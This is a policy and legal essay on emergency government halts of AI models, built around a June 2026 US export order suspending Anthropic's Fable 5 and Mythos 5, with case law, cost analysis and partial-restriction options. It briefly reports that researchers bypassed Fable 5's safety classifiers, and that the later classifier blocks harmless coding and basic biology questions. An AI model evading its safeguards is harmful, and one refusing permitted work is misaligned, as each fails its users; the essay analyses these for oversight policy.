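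An emergency makes it riskier for the government to wait. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city health officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone putrid. The company refused, arguing that the meat was frozen and could wait for a court to examine it. The Supreme Court let the city decide whether to wait, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards and the officials would then have to prove that the meat was bad. Today, a later hearing can end a mistaken halt of an AI system, but the company will rarely be compensated for its losses, because federal law bars most damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions.

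The danger does not have to be deadly for the government to act before a hearing. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the government had repeatedly seized shipments of a food supplement because officials thought its sales booklet misled buyers. The Court allowed the seizures without a prior hearing because each one led to a court case in which the distributor could defend its product.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a better precedent for AI because it concerned an order to stop work. A federal law required inspectors to close a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine. The Court upheld the law, noting that Congress had defined "imminent danger" specifically enough to limit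 what an inspector could do.

### What officials owe afterwards

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York's racing authorities suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court allowed them to do this before a hearing, but found it unconstitutional that state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing and decision afterward. The authorities had 30 days after a hearing to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before learning that it was a mistake.

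A longer wait can be lawful if someone independent has already checked the accusation. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, had suspended an Iowa bank president after a grand jury indicted him. He could have to wait up to 90 days for a hearing and a decision. The Court allowed that wait, partly because the indictment showed that the suspension was not arbitrary. In June 2026, nobody outside the government had checked the accusation.

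Congress can also set a time limit by law, and *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) stops an agency from evading it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days without a hearing. It suspended trading in one mining company's stock for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. The Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing an order on the same facts. The ruling interpreted a statute, not the Constitution, so it helps a company only where Congress has set a time limit, and the export rule used against Anthropic has none.

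### Five days for pilots and airlines

An AI law could largely copy a procedure from aviation. The FAA can revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate with immediate effect if it finds an emergency. An airline that loses its certificate this way must stop flying, but it has 48 hours to ask the NTSB, which is independent of the FAA, to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB must answer within five days of the request, so at most a week after the revocation. If it finds no emergency, the airline can fly while its appeal continues. The NTSB must decide the whole case within 60 days of the filing of the appeal, and the losing side can go to court.

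On that timetable, Anthropic could have asked for a review by Sunday, June 14, and had an answer by Friday, June 19. Negotiations took until June 30.

An NTSB judge generally assumes that the FAA's allegations are true and decides only whether they justify acting immediately. A reviewer of an AI suspension would have to examine the technical evidence as well, because the main dispute in June was about what the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards allowed an attacker to do. The reviewer would also have to be independent. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

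### National security and advance notice

In August, Judge Garcia (2026), writing for a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected as a general rule the argument officials often make that national security excuses them from giving notice. The case, *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, involved a company that makes laser sensors for cars. The Defense Department had put Hesai on a list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain government contracts and damaged its reputation.

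The court held that officials had to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the listing final. They could delay this only if they had a "particularized" reason why early notice would do harm. The department suggested that a company might hide its ties to a foreign government, but did not explain how a publicly traded company already on the list would do so. By contrast, the Supreme Court had let officials seize a yacht without warning because its owner could have sailed it away.

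The ruling entitled Hesai to a proper procedure, not to removal from the list. The court did not require the company to show that its evidence would have changed the outcome. With such a requirement, officials could skip the hearing and then point out that nobody knew what the company would have said.

### The European Union: reasons, proportionality and suspension

EU law has similar requirements, though their legal basis is different. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them, the right to see their file, and the right to be given reasons for the decision. EU courts also require a measure to be proportionate, so an authority that can remove the danger with a lighter measure must use it.

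In the leading case on emergencies, the EU froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2001 without telling him why. In 2008 the Court of Justice accepted that the authorities did not have to warn him, since he could have moved the money, but held that they should have given him the reasons with the freeze or as soon as possible afterwards. It annulled the measure as it applied to him but kept it in place for up to three months so that the authorities could correct the procedure. In a 2011 case about an Iranian opposition group, the court held that the need for surprise does not justify staying silent when an authority renews a freeze, because the target already knows about it.

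Authorities do not need proof of harm to act. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic that Pfizer sold for animal feed, although scientists disagreed about whether it made human infections harder to treat. But the court said a purely hypothetical risk would not be enough. An AI regulator could probably rely on a successful test attack, but probably not on the general observation that every model can be jailbroken.

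A company can ask a judge to suspend a measure while the court considers its case. It must show that its case is plausible and that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs both sides' interests. EU judges rarely treat lost revenue as irreparable, because a court can award money later. They refused Pfizer a suspension but granted one to IMS Health, which stood to lose control of its copyright. An AI developer that lost a few weeks' sales would struggle to meet this test unless the halt threatened its survival.

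### What the June letter left out

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic fell short by most of these standards. It was secret, and as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, it did not explain which military-intelligence uses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made possible. Without that explanation, Anthropic could not have rebutted the finding even if it had been given a chance to respond.

The 90-minute ultimatum might have counted as an informal hearing. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), about a fired school security guard, the Supreme Court held that a short exchange before the decision can be enough if a full hearing follows. But the employer must explain its evidence and let the employee give their side. If officials gave no details in their first call, as a source close to Anthropic said, a two-page summary of what they thought the bypass did would have supplied the missing explanation.

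However, the government would have had a good answer to a constitutional claim. A company has to show that it lost something the Constitution protects, and the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. This argument is weaker for the part of the order that covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

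Suing would also have been difficult because the export control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that they judged the evidence badly, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

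### Legion LegalTech: a customer sues

Anthropic did not go to court over the June order, but one of its customers did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reported that Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed its complaint in Washington on June 23. Legion depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked a judge to vacate the order, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

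Customers have little constitutional protection in this situation. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move. The Court reasoned that the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. Legion's better argument was that the department had no power to issue the order.

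Lutnick withdrew the controls seven days later, which left no order to vacate, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether the order was lawful. Officials can sometimes avoid an unfavourable precedent this way. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the no-fly list after the government had taken him off it, because it had not shown that it would not put him back. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls, so Legion could have made the same argument.

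A halt of a few weeks is very hard to challenge in court. A challenger has to file within days, and the developer, which has the most evidence, may prefer to negotiate.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic did sue over an earlier dispute, and the results show how differently judges can treat the same evidence. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

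Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The department then formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. Because all challenges under one of them must go to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had to sue in both Washington and California.

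On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She based her decision on the government's motive and its thin evidence. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. In it, they warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do that to a model already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The only remaining reason was that officials no longer trusted the company because of its criticism, and Lin concluded that they had retaliated against it for protected speech. Hegseth had considered the company essential enough to compel its services days before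 he called it a threat, and the department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

She also applied the three *Mathews* factors and found a due process violation. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The risk of error was high because the memo rested on a misunderstanding of how the technology works, which Anthropic could have corrected if officials had asked. The department had shown no urgency, since it tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

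The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the department's other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict. But it sped up the case because Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

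On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found enough evidence of risk in Anthropic's own restrictions. They had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure that it would work when needed. The majority found no due process violation because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company respond. The statute allows officials to delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires it.

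Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department acted only after the company refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free-speech question.

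The rulings differ partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin's case included Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which went far beyond choosing a supplier. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain. The statutes also differ, since the one in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person". But Lin also set aside a formal designation with much the same effect as the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, so the two courts disagree about whether the department had a genuine security concern.

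Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's views alone did not provoke the department. It is weaker evidence that officials needed to act immediately, because the department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department's need for certainty about a critical supplier, but agreed with Lin that "national security" must not end judicial review. He had also filed a brief supporting the government in Washington.

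Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

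Ordinary courts are too slow to be the only check on a halt. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to answer Anthropic's emergency motion, ten days longer than the whole June halt, and 200 days to decide the case. Lin was faster, issuing a temporary order within about two and a half weeks.

### Is restricting a model restricting speech?

Both Pentagon rulings were about punishing a company for what it had said. Neither decided whether a model's answers are speech, and Lin expressly left open Anthropic's argument that the government had discriminated against a viewpoint.

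Older cases on encryption software give developers some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by a law professor who wanted to publish encryption programs without an export licence. But the court said the government may have more room to regulate code because of what it does when someone runs it. By that reasoning, officials could restrict an AI's help with breaking into a power company more easily than its essay about hacking. An order halting the whole model would cut off both, along with recipes and tax advice, and would be harder to defend as narrow.

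First Amendment protection is less obvious for a hosted model than for published code. Anthropic does not write each answer, and users do not receive the underlying program. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat its chatbot's output as protected speech. But the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information, so users might have their own claim.

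Legion made the related argument that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law exempts from some controls. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that this exemption belongs to a different statute from the one Lutnick used. It suggests a more plausible argument, based on an export rule that exempts software already widely available to the public. Applying even that rule to Fable 5 would be a stretch, because Anthropic let the public use the model but not copy it.

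If courts did treat model answers as speech, officials would need much faster procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor either to approve a film or to go to court to block it within a short, fixed period, and to bear the burden of proof there. A halt "until further notice" would almost certainly fail that test.

### Secrecy, favouritism and the cost of warning

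Some evidence about a dangerous model will be classified, and publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but a company can answer evidence that the public hasn't seen. In the June case, the central evidence was a report by Amazon's researchers, who had already sent it to Anthropic. The Defense Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, so officials could probably have shown at least some of its staff much of what was classified. A developer without a clearance could get an unclassified summary, and a judge could read the rest in private.

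The risk of favouritism is a stronger argument for requiring written reasons than fairness to one company. Three days after the June order, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, warned in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) against "politically unfavored actors" having to withdraw models late on a Friday. He thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The timing was suspicious, since the D.C. Circuit had heard the Pentagon case less than a month earlier. But Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days and later praised the company, which would be unusual if the order were a vendetta. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the department never published its evidence. A political motive would have been much harder to hide if officials had been required to explain why they halted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5,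 which Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities.

The main objections to a hearing before a halt are that it takes time and that it warns people who might misuse the delay. An attacker who learned that a model was about to go offline could rush to use it. Officials can largely avoid this by notifying the developer privately, because a developer that hosts its model has little reason to tip off attackers and can watch for a surge in suspicious requests. But a developer about to publish a model's weights could upload them within hours of a warning, and no later order could retrieve them. Officials should be able to act without notice in that case.

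A hearing that takes weeks is too slow when a model is already helping attackers, so suspending the model before a hearing is justified. The company should still receive written reasons afterwards, because writing them takes hours and does not put the model back online.

### The minimum the cases support

The rulings do not support giving every developer a full hearing before a halt. They do support four safeguards, all of which leave officials free to act on the same day:

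- Officials give the company written reasons with the order, or within a day or two, and show it the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest. Hesai and Kadi both won because officials had not done this.
- They hear the company first if a few hours' delay is safe. If not, they explain what specific harm the delay would cause.
- Someone independent of the agency decides within about a week whether the emergency is real. *Barry v. Barchi* requires a prompt hearing without fixing a number of days, but mine operators and airlines get an answer to an urgent request in five.
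- The order expires on a fixed date, perhaps after 30 days as under the mining law, unless the agency proves its case at a full hearing. It cannot renew the order on the same facts.

Congress would have to write the last two into law to make them dependable, because the Constitution sets no exact deadlines and the Court in *SEC v. Sloan* enforced only limits already in the statute. None of these cases requires officials to tell a company what it must fix for the halt to end. A developer could therefore receive reasons, a hearing and a prompt ruling, and still not know how to get its model back online.

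## Reversibility: what a halt costs and what it cannot undo

Courts let officials halt a product before a hearing partly because a later hearing can correct a mistake. For an AI model, this reasoning depends on whether the authority can undo the halt and whether anyone can undo the harm if the model stays available. People often treat these as one question.

A developer can switch a hosted model off and on again. Fable 5 was back the day after Lutnick withdrew his order. Harm is often harder to reverse. An attacker who has copied a hospital's patient records will not give them back. Someone who has obtained working attack code from a model still has it after the model goes offline, although the vulnerable software's owner can fix the flaw. Nobody can retrieve weights that people have downloaded. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, therefore takes seriously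 the argument that a government cannot wait for certainty, because "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated".

The risk of irreversible harm favours halting early, but it cannot be the only consideration. Any new model might have an undiscovered dangerous ability, so officials who considered only irreversible harm would halt every new model.

### A rule for weighing one day's halt

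A rough rule is to halt a model when p × h × e is greater than c:

- p is the probability that the danger is real;
- h is the expected harm per day if it is;
- e is the share of that harm that a halt would prevent;
- c is the daily cost of the halt, to customers as well as the developer.

In an invented example, officials think there is a 5% chance that a new model helps criminals break into banks (p = 0.05). If it does, they expect $200 million of damage a day. A halt would prevent 90% of that (e = 0.9), because some criminals would succeed with other tools. The halt then prevents 0.05 × $200 million × 0.9 = $9 million of expected harm a day. If it costs $5 million a day, officials should order it, even though there is a 95% chance that the model is harmless.

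With these figures, a halt is worthwhile whenever p is above about 2.8%, so a low trigger standard can be reasonable when the possible harm is very large. Officials can use the same calculation to decide when to lift the halt. If a week of tests brings p down to 2%, the halt prevents only $3.6 million a day in expected harm, and they should lift it.

If the developer had published the model's weights a month ago, the criminals would already have copies, and e would fall to 0.1. The halt would then prevent $1 million of expected harm a day and cost five times as much. Officials should order it only if they think the danger is more than 25% likely. An order against an open-weight model is therefore far more valuable before the weights are released.

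The rule treats each day separately, so it ignores the value of finishing tests sooner. Suppose p is only 0.02, which means the rule favours leaving the model on. Testers need ten days to settle the matter while the model is on sale, but only three if it is offline and the developer's engineers work full-time to help. Waiting ten days exposes people to $36 million of expected harm that a halt would have prevented. A three-day halt costs about $15 million, so it is the better choice. It may also reduce harm after it ends, if banks use the time to repair their software or the developer trains a better safeguard.

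Some losses also continue after a halt ends. With the original figures, an 18-day halt prevents $162 million of expected harm and costs $90 million. If it also drives away customers who would have spent another $100 million, it looks like a mistake. But rivals gain most of those sales, so the economy loses less than the developer does.

The rule also treats steady losses and a disaster alike if their averages are equal. A one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a $200 billion attack has the same average daily loss as thefts of $200 million every day. A country can absorb the thefts much more easily, so officials could reasonably halt a model over the risk of a disaster even where a halt narrowly fails the rule's test.

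### When another model can do the same

Rival models can lower e just as public weights do, because an attacker who loses one model can switch to another. This was Anthropic's main argument in June. The company found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so an attacker can run them without being monitored, whereas Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to find and study attacks.

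If those tests were sound, halting Fable 5 prevented almost none of the harm that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. Officials feared abilities beyond the demonstration, for which e could have been much higher. It was probably higher for Mythos 5 too. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter against the order, said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. But only vetted partners had Mythos 5, which made misuse less likely unless the suspicions about a group linked to China were right.

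Hoefer describes two ways to decide which models to control. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can control any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. The cost rule supports asking what the model adds, since a halt that changes nothing for attackers has drawbacks but no benefit. Hoefer expects officials to drift towards controlling abilities because it is easier to test one model than to keep up with every serious rival, which judging what a model adds would require. He also points out that waiting for proof that an ability is new may mean acting too late.

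Officials can allow for that uncertainty and still take rival models into account. Suppose they think it equally likely that other models can match the dangerous ability (e = 0.1) and that none can (e = 0.9). The average is 0.5, so with the original figures a halt prevents $5 million of expected harm a day, exactly what it costs. Running the same attack on a few rival models for a day could then show whether a halt is worth its cost.

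### What the 18-day outage cost Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Fable 5 later accounted for about 11% of what American companies spent on Anthropic's tools. If that share held for all its customers, Fable 5 brought in roughly $20 million a day in July. The halt probably cost Anthropic less than that per day, since the model was only three days old and customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

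Few businesses appear to have left Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses spending data from the payments company's business customers, found that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. But Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens (the units of text that models process and developers charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp attributes the difference to price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much. Analysts and investors told Hammond that political uncertainty had become a secondary factor.

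The averages obscure the harm to customers who depended on the newest models, such as Legion LegalTech, which called the harm to its business existential. Few customers were in this position because the halt came so early. The research firm Forrester judged that the direct loss was limited because businesses had had only 72 hours to build Fable 5 into their systems, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026). The 2023 paper *Deployment Corrections* made the same point about two older models, Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, which their makers withdrew after 16 hours and three days respectively, before much else relied on them. Halting a model that has run customer service desks for a year would cost far more, so c rises with every month that officials wait.

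Some customers switched. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June. Over the same period, the share of the Chinese developer Z.ai rose from zero to 6.7%. Z.ai had released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 four days after the halt. The article concludes that the halt permanently changed the market.

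The figures do not show that. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before Fable 5 came out, so about half the drop only reversed the gain from the launch, and its traffic in late June was still roughly a fifth higher than before the release. GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much as Fable 5 and would probably have won customers anyway. Companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-July those models handled 58% of the tokens that American firms processed on OpenRouter, and attributed the shift to price and performance. OpenRouter's users are also unusual, since Ramp found that only 6.1% of businesses using AI paid for platforms that offer open-source models, a share that grew by 0.2 points in July.

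The halt may have slightly sped up the move to open-weight models, which matters for safety because a later halt would not stop customers or attackers who have switched to them.

Investors recovered their confidence quickly. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared one forecaster's estimates from before and during the halt. The central forecast for Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion a year. The low-end estimate of its stock market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then rose to about $720 billion once Lutnick lifted the order. Anthropic priced its share offering on November 18, a month earlier than the pre-halt forecast. It warned in its prospectus that similar government actions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic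 warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). This warning is weak evidence of damage because companies going public tend to list every risk they can think of.

### Cyber defenders and allied governments

By June 16 nearly 150 security leaders had signed Stamos's letter, Axios reported. The letter said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", and it argued that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's weaker models had the same ability that alarmed officials. If so, defenders could use those models too, and losing Fable 5 for 18 days did them little harm. Losing Mythos 5 harmed them more because no other model matched it. Its approved American users went without it for two weeks, and some foreign partners for longer. The harm is hard to measure, because a flaw that nobody looked for in June stays unknown until someone exploits it.

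Defenders also got back a less useful model when the halt ended. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, had warned that any fix would make the model less useful for defence. She was largely right, because Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained of blocked answers to basic biology questions. Her other warning, that no new frontier models could come out under such a policy, was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 within a month.

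Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many allied governments were using it to find flaws in critical systems, and that the order made no exception for them. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that nobody should have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

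It is much less clear that anyone acted on these doubts. The EU had launched its programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology before the halt. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, which is subject to the same US government. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to worry the administration. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, thought the order undermined the administration's own programme for selling American AI abroad. But Hoefer said in the Axios article *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the order could be a one-off.

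Nearly all these reactions come from the first week, when nobody knew how long the halt would last. Hammond reported that worries about further limits on Fable 5 had receded by August, but his sources were analysts and investors talking about companies. A government that decides to build its own models needs years to do it, so the effect on allies could still be the most lasting harm.

### Halting only part of a model

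Officials can avoid much of this cost by restricting a model instead of shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections*, a paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, borrows this idea from cybersecurity incident response. It lists limits on who may use a model, how much, for what purposes and with which capabilities, with shutdown as the most drastic step. The paper proposes smaller steps because a company whose customers rely on a model may hesitate to switch it off.

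The cost rule can also be used to choose between these steps, with the best being the one that prevents the most harm after subtracting its cost. The table again uses invented figures, with expected harm of $10 million a day (p × h) if officials do nothing.

| Measure | Share of harm prevented (e) | Harm prevented per day | Cost per day | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down | 0.9 | $9 million | $5 million | $4 million |
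| Block one capability | 0.7 | $7 million | $0.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Admit only approved users | 0.8 | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Lower usage limits | 0.2 | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Return to an earlier version | 0.85 | $8.5 million | $1.5 million | $7 million |

A return to an earlier version does best here, as it did for the Airbus A320, but Fable 5 had no earlier version.

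Blocking one capability, as Fable 5's classifiers do, is the closest substitute. The value of e then depends on how much the filter misses.

Restricting a model to approved users, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI with GPT-5.6, keeps it available where it does the most good. *Deployment Corrections* describes an invented case in which this would fail. Attackers use a leaked model to break through another company's safeguards. The company considers keeping its approved customers online, but shuts everything down because it decides the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

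Lower rate limits help when an attacker needs to send many prompts. In another of the paper's invented cases, networks of AI agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer cuts the number of prompts each customer can send per hour but exempts emergency services and energy companies. The same limit would do little to stop someone who needs only one good piece of attack code.

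A developer can apply these measures only while it controls access. The paper excludes open-source models because such restrictions are "largely unenforceable" once others have the weights.

As written, the June order required only a partial halt. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down for the general public. It became a total shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. An internet address shows a user's approximate location but not their nationality.

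The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would make a similar order narrower in practice, but they would require a company to check the identity of millions of people, and a determined spy could use someone else's account. Nationality was also a poor way to define the danger, since an American criminal could have used the bypass just as well.

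Officials could have ordered Anthropic to send every security-related coding request to Opus 4.8 until the company had trained a better classifier. Some requests would still have reached Fable 5, because Amazon's technique worked by getting past the existing classifiers. But lawyers, translators and most programmers could have kept using Fable 5. To write such an order, officials would have had to know what Anthropic could switch off that night, and they could have asked, since they were already on the phone with the company.

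## Remedies that meet the order but not its purpose

Losses grow the longer a halt lasts, so the company and its customers press for it to end, and the officials who ordered it often want it over too. Under that pressure, officials can accept a remedy that meets the terms of the order but not its purpose.

A remedy can meet an order but not its purpose even when everyone acts honestly. Suppose the agency that halted the gas heaters blames the new valve and orders the maker to replace it. The repaired heaters pass their laboratory test and, with winter coming, the agency lifts the halt. But the burner also gives off carbon monoxide in homes with narrow chimneys, which the test missed because the laboratory was well ventilated. Once the maker has fixed the fault named in the order and the heaters are back on sale, nobody has much reason to look for another.

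The same thing happened, or nearly did, in several of the earlier cases. Inspections of the 737-9 could find missing bolts but could not fix the problems at the factory that had left them out, Meta's fee risked keeping out the same companies as its ban, and Grok still made sexualised pictures after X had announced limits. The best-documented example involves a drug, because European regulators required its makers to measure whether the remedy worked.

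### Hydroxyethyl starch: training doctors who already knew the rules

Doctors use infusions of hydroxyethyl starch to restore blood volume after sudden blood loss. Large trials published in 2008 and 2012 found that patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, were more likely to die within 90 days if they received it. In 2013 EU regulators barred its use in people who had sepsis or were critically ill, and limited it to sudden blood loss that salt solutions alone could not treat. They also ordered the makers to run two more trials, with final reports due by the end of 2016. By then the trials had not begun, according to arznei-telegramm, a German drug bulletin.

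The makers also had to study whether doctors were following the limits. In the 2017 results, which covered 11 countries, about 9% of the patients who received the drug were critically ill and 3–4% had sepsis. Since 1.5 to 2 million people in the EU received it each year, this implied that roughly 45,000 to 80,000 of them had sepsis and could be killed by the drug.

The safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended suspension in January 2018. In April the European Commission asked it to reconsider whether any country would have an unmet medical need without the drug and whether new safeguards might work. Fifteen EU countries and Norway expected no unmet need, while eight said a suspension would affect their hospitals. In May the committee recommended suspension again. It argued that some doctors were breaking the rules deliberately, so more education would not help, and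 that supplying only accredited hospitals was unlikely to work either.

A group representing the national drug regulators made the next decision, choosing the safeguards in June. EMA's *Scientific conclusions and CMDh's detailed explanation on the scientific grounds for differences* records that the group thought there was too little evidence that doctors were breaking the rules on purpose. The group required warnings on the packaging, a letter to doctors and a "controlled access programme", under which the makers would train staff and supply only hospitals they had accredited. It also ordered another study to find out whether these measures worked.

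The safeguards were meant to correct ignorance, although the committee had twice named deliberate choice as part of the problem. The group also had the makers decide which hospitals qualified to buy their product. But the group did build a check into the remedy, and without that check the failure might never have come to light.

### What the study found

The makers, Fresenius Kabi and B. Braun, sponsored the study, but the EMA committee agreed the protocol beforehand. Researchers reviewed the charts of 1,851 patients who received the drug between May 2019 and September 2020 in 32 accredited hospitals in nine countries. They checked each of 1,863 prescriptions against the official instructions on who may receive the drug, for what purpose and at what dose.

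According to EMA's *PRAC non-interventional imposed PASS final study report assessment report* (2022), 23.9% of prescriptions broke at least one rule. Nearly 19% were for an unapproved purpose, and 6.5% (122) went to patients who should never have received the drug, including 66 who were critically ill and 18 with sepsis. Only 0.16% had the wrong dose or duration. Some prescriptions broke more than one rule.

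| Country | Hospitals | Prescriptions | Share that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10 | 660 | 5.7% |
| France | 6 | 305 | 39.9% |
| Spain | 3 | 255 | Under 20% |
| Czech Republic | 4 | 224 | Under 20% |
| Hungary | 3 | 121 | Under 20% |
| Belgium | 2 | 119 | 94.1% |
| Poland | 1 | 81 | 25.9% |
| Netherlands | 1 | 60 | 85.0% |
| Italy | 2 | 38 | 81.6% |

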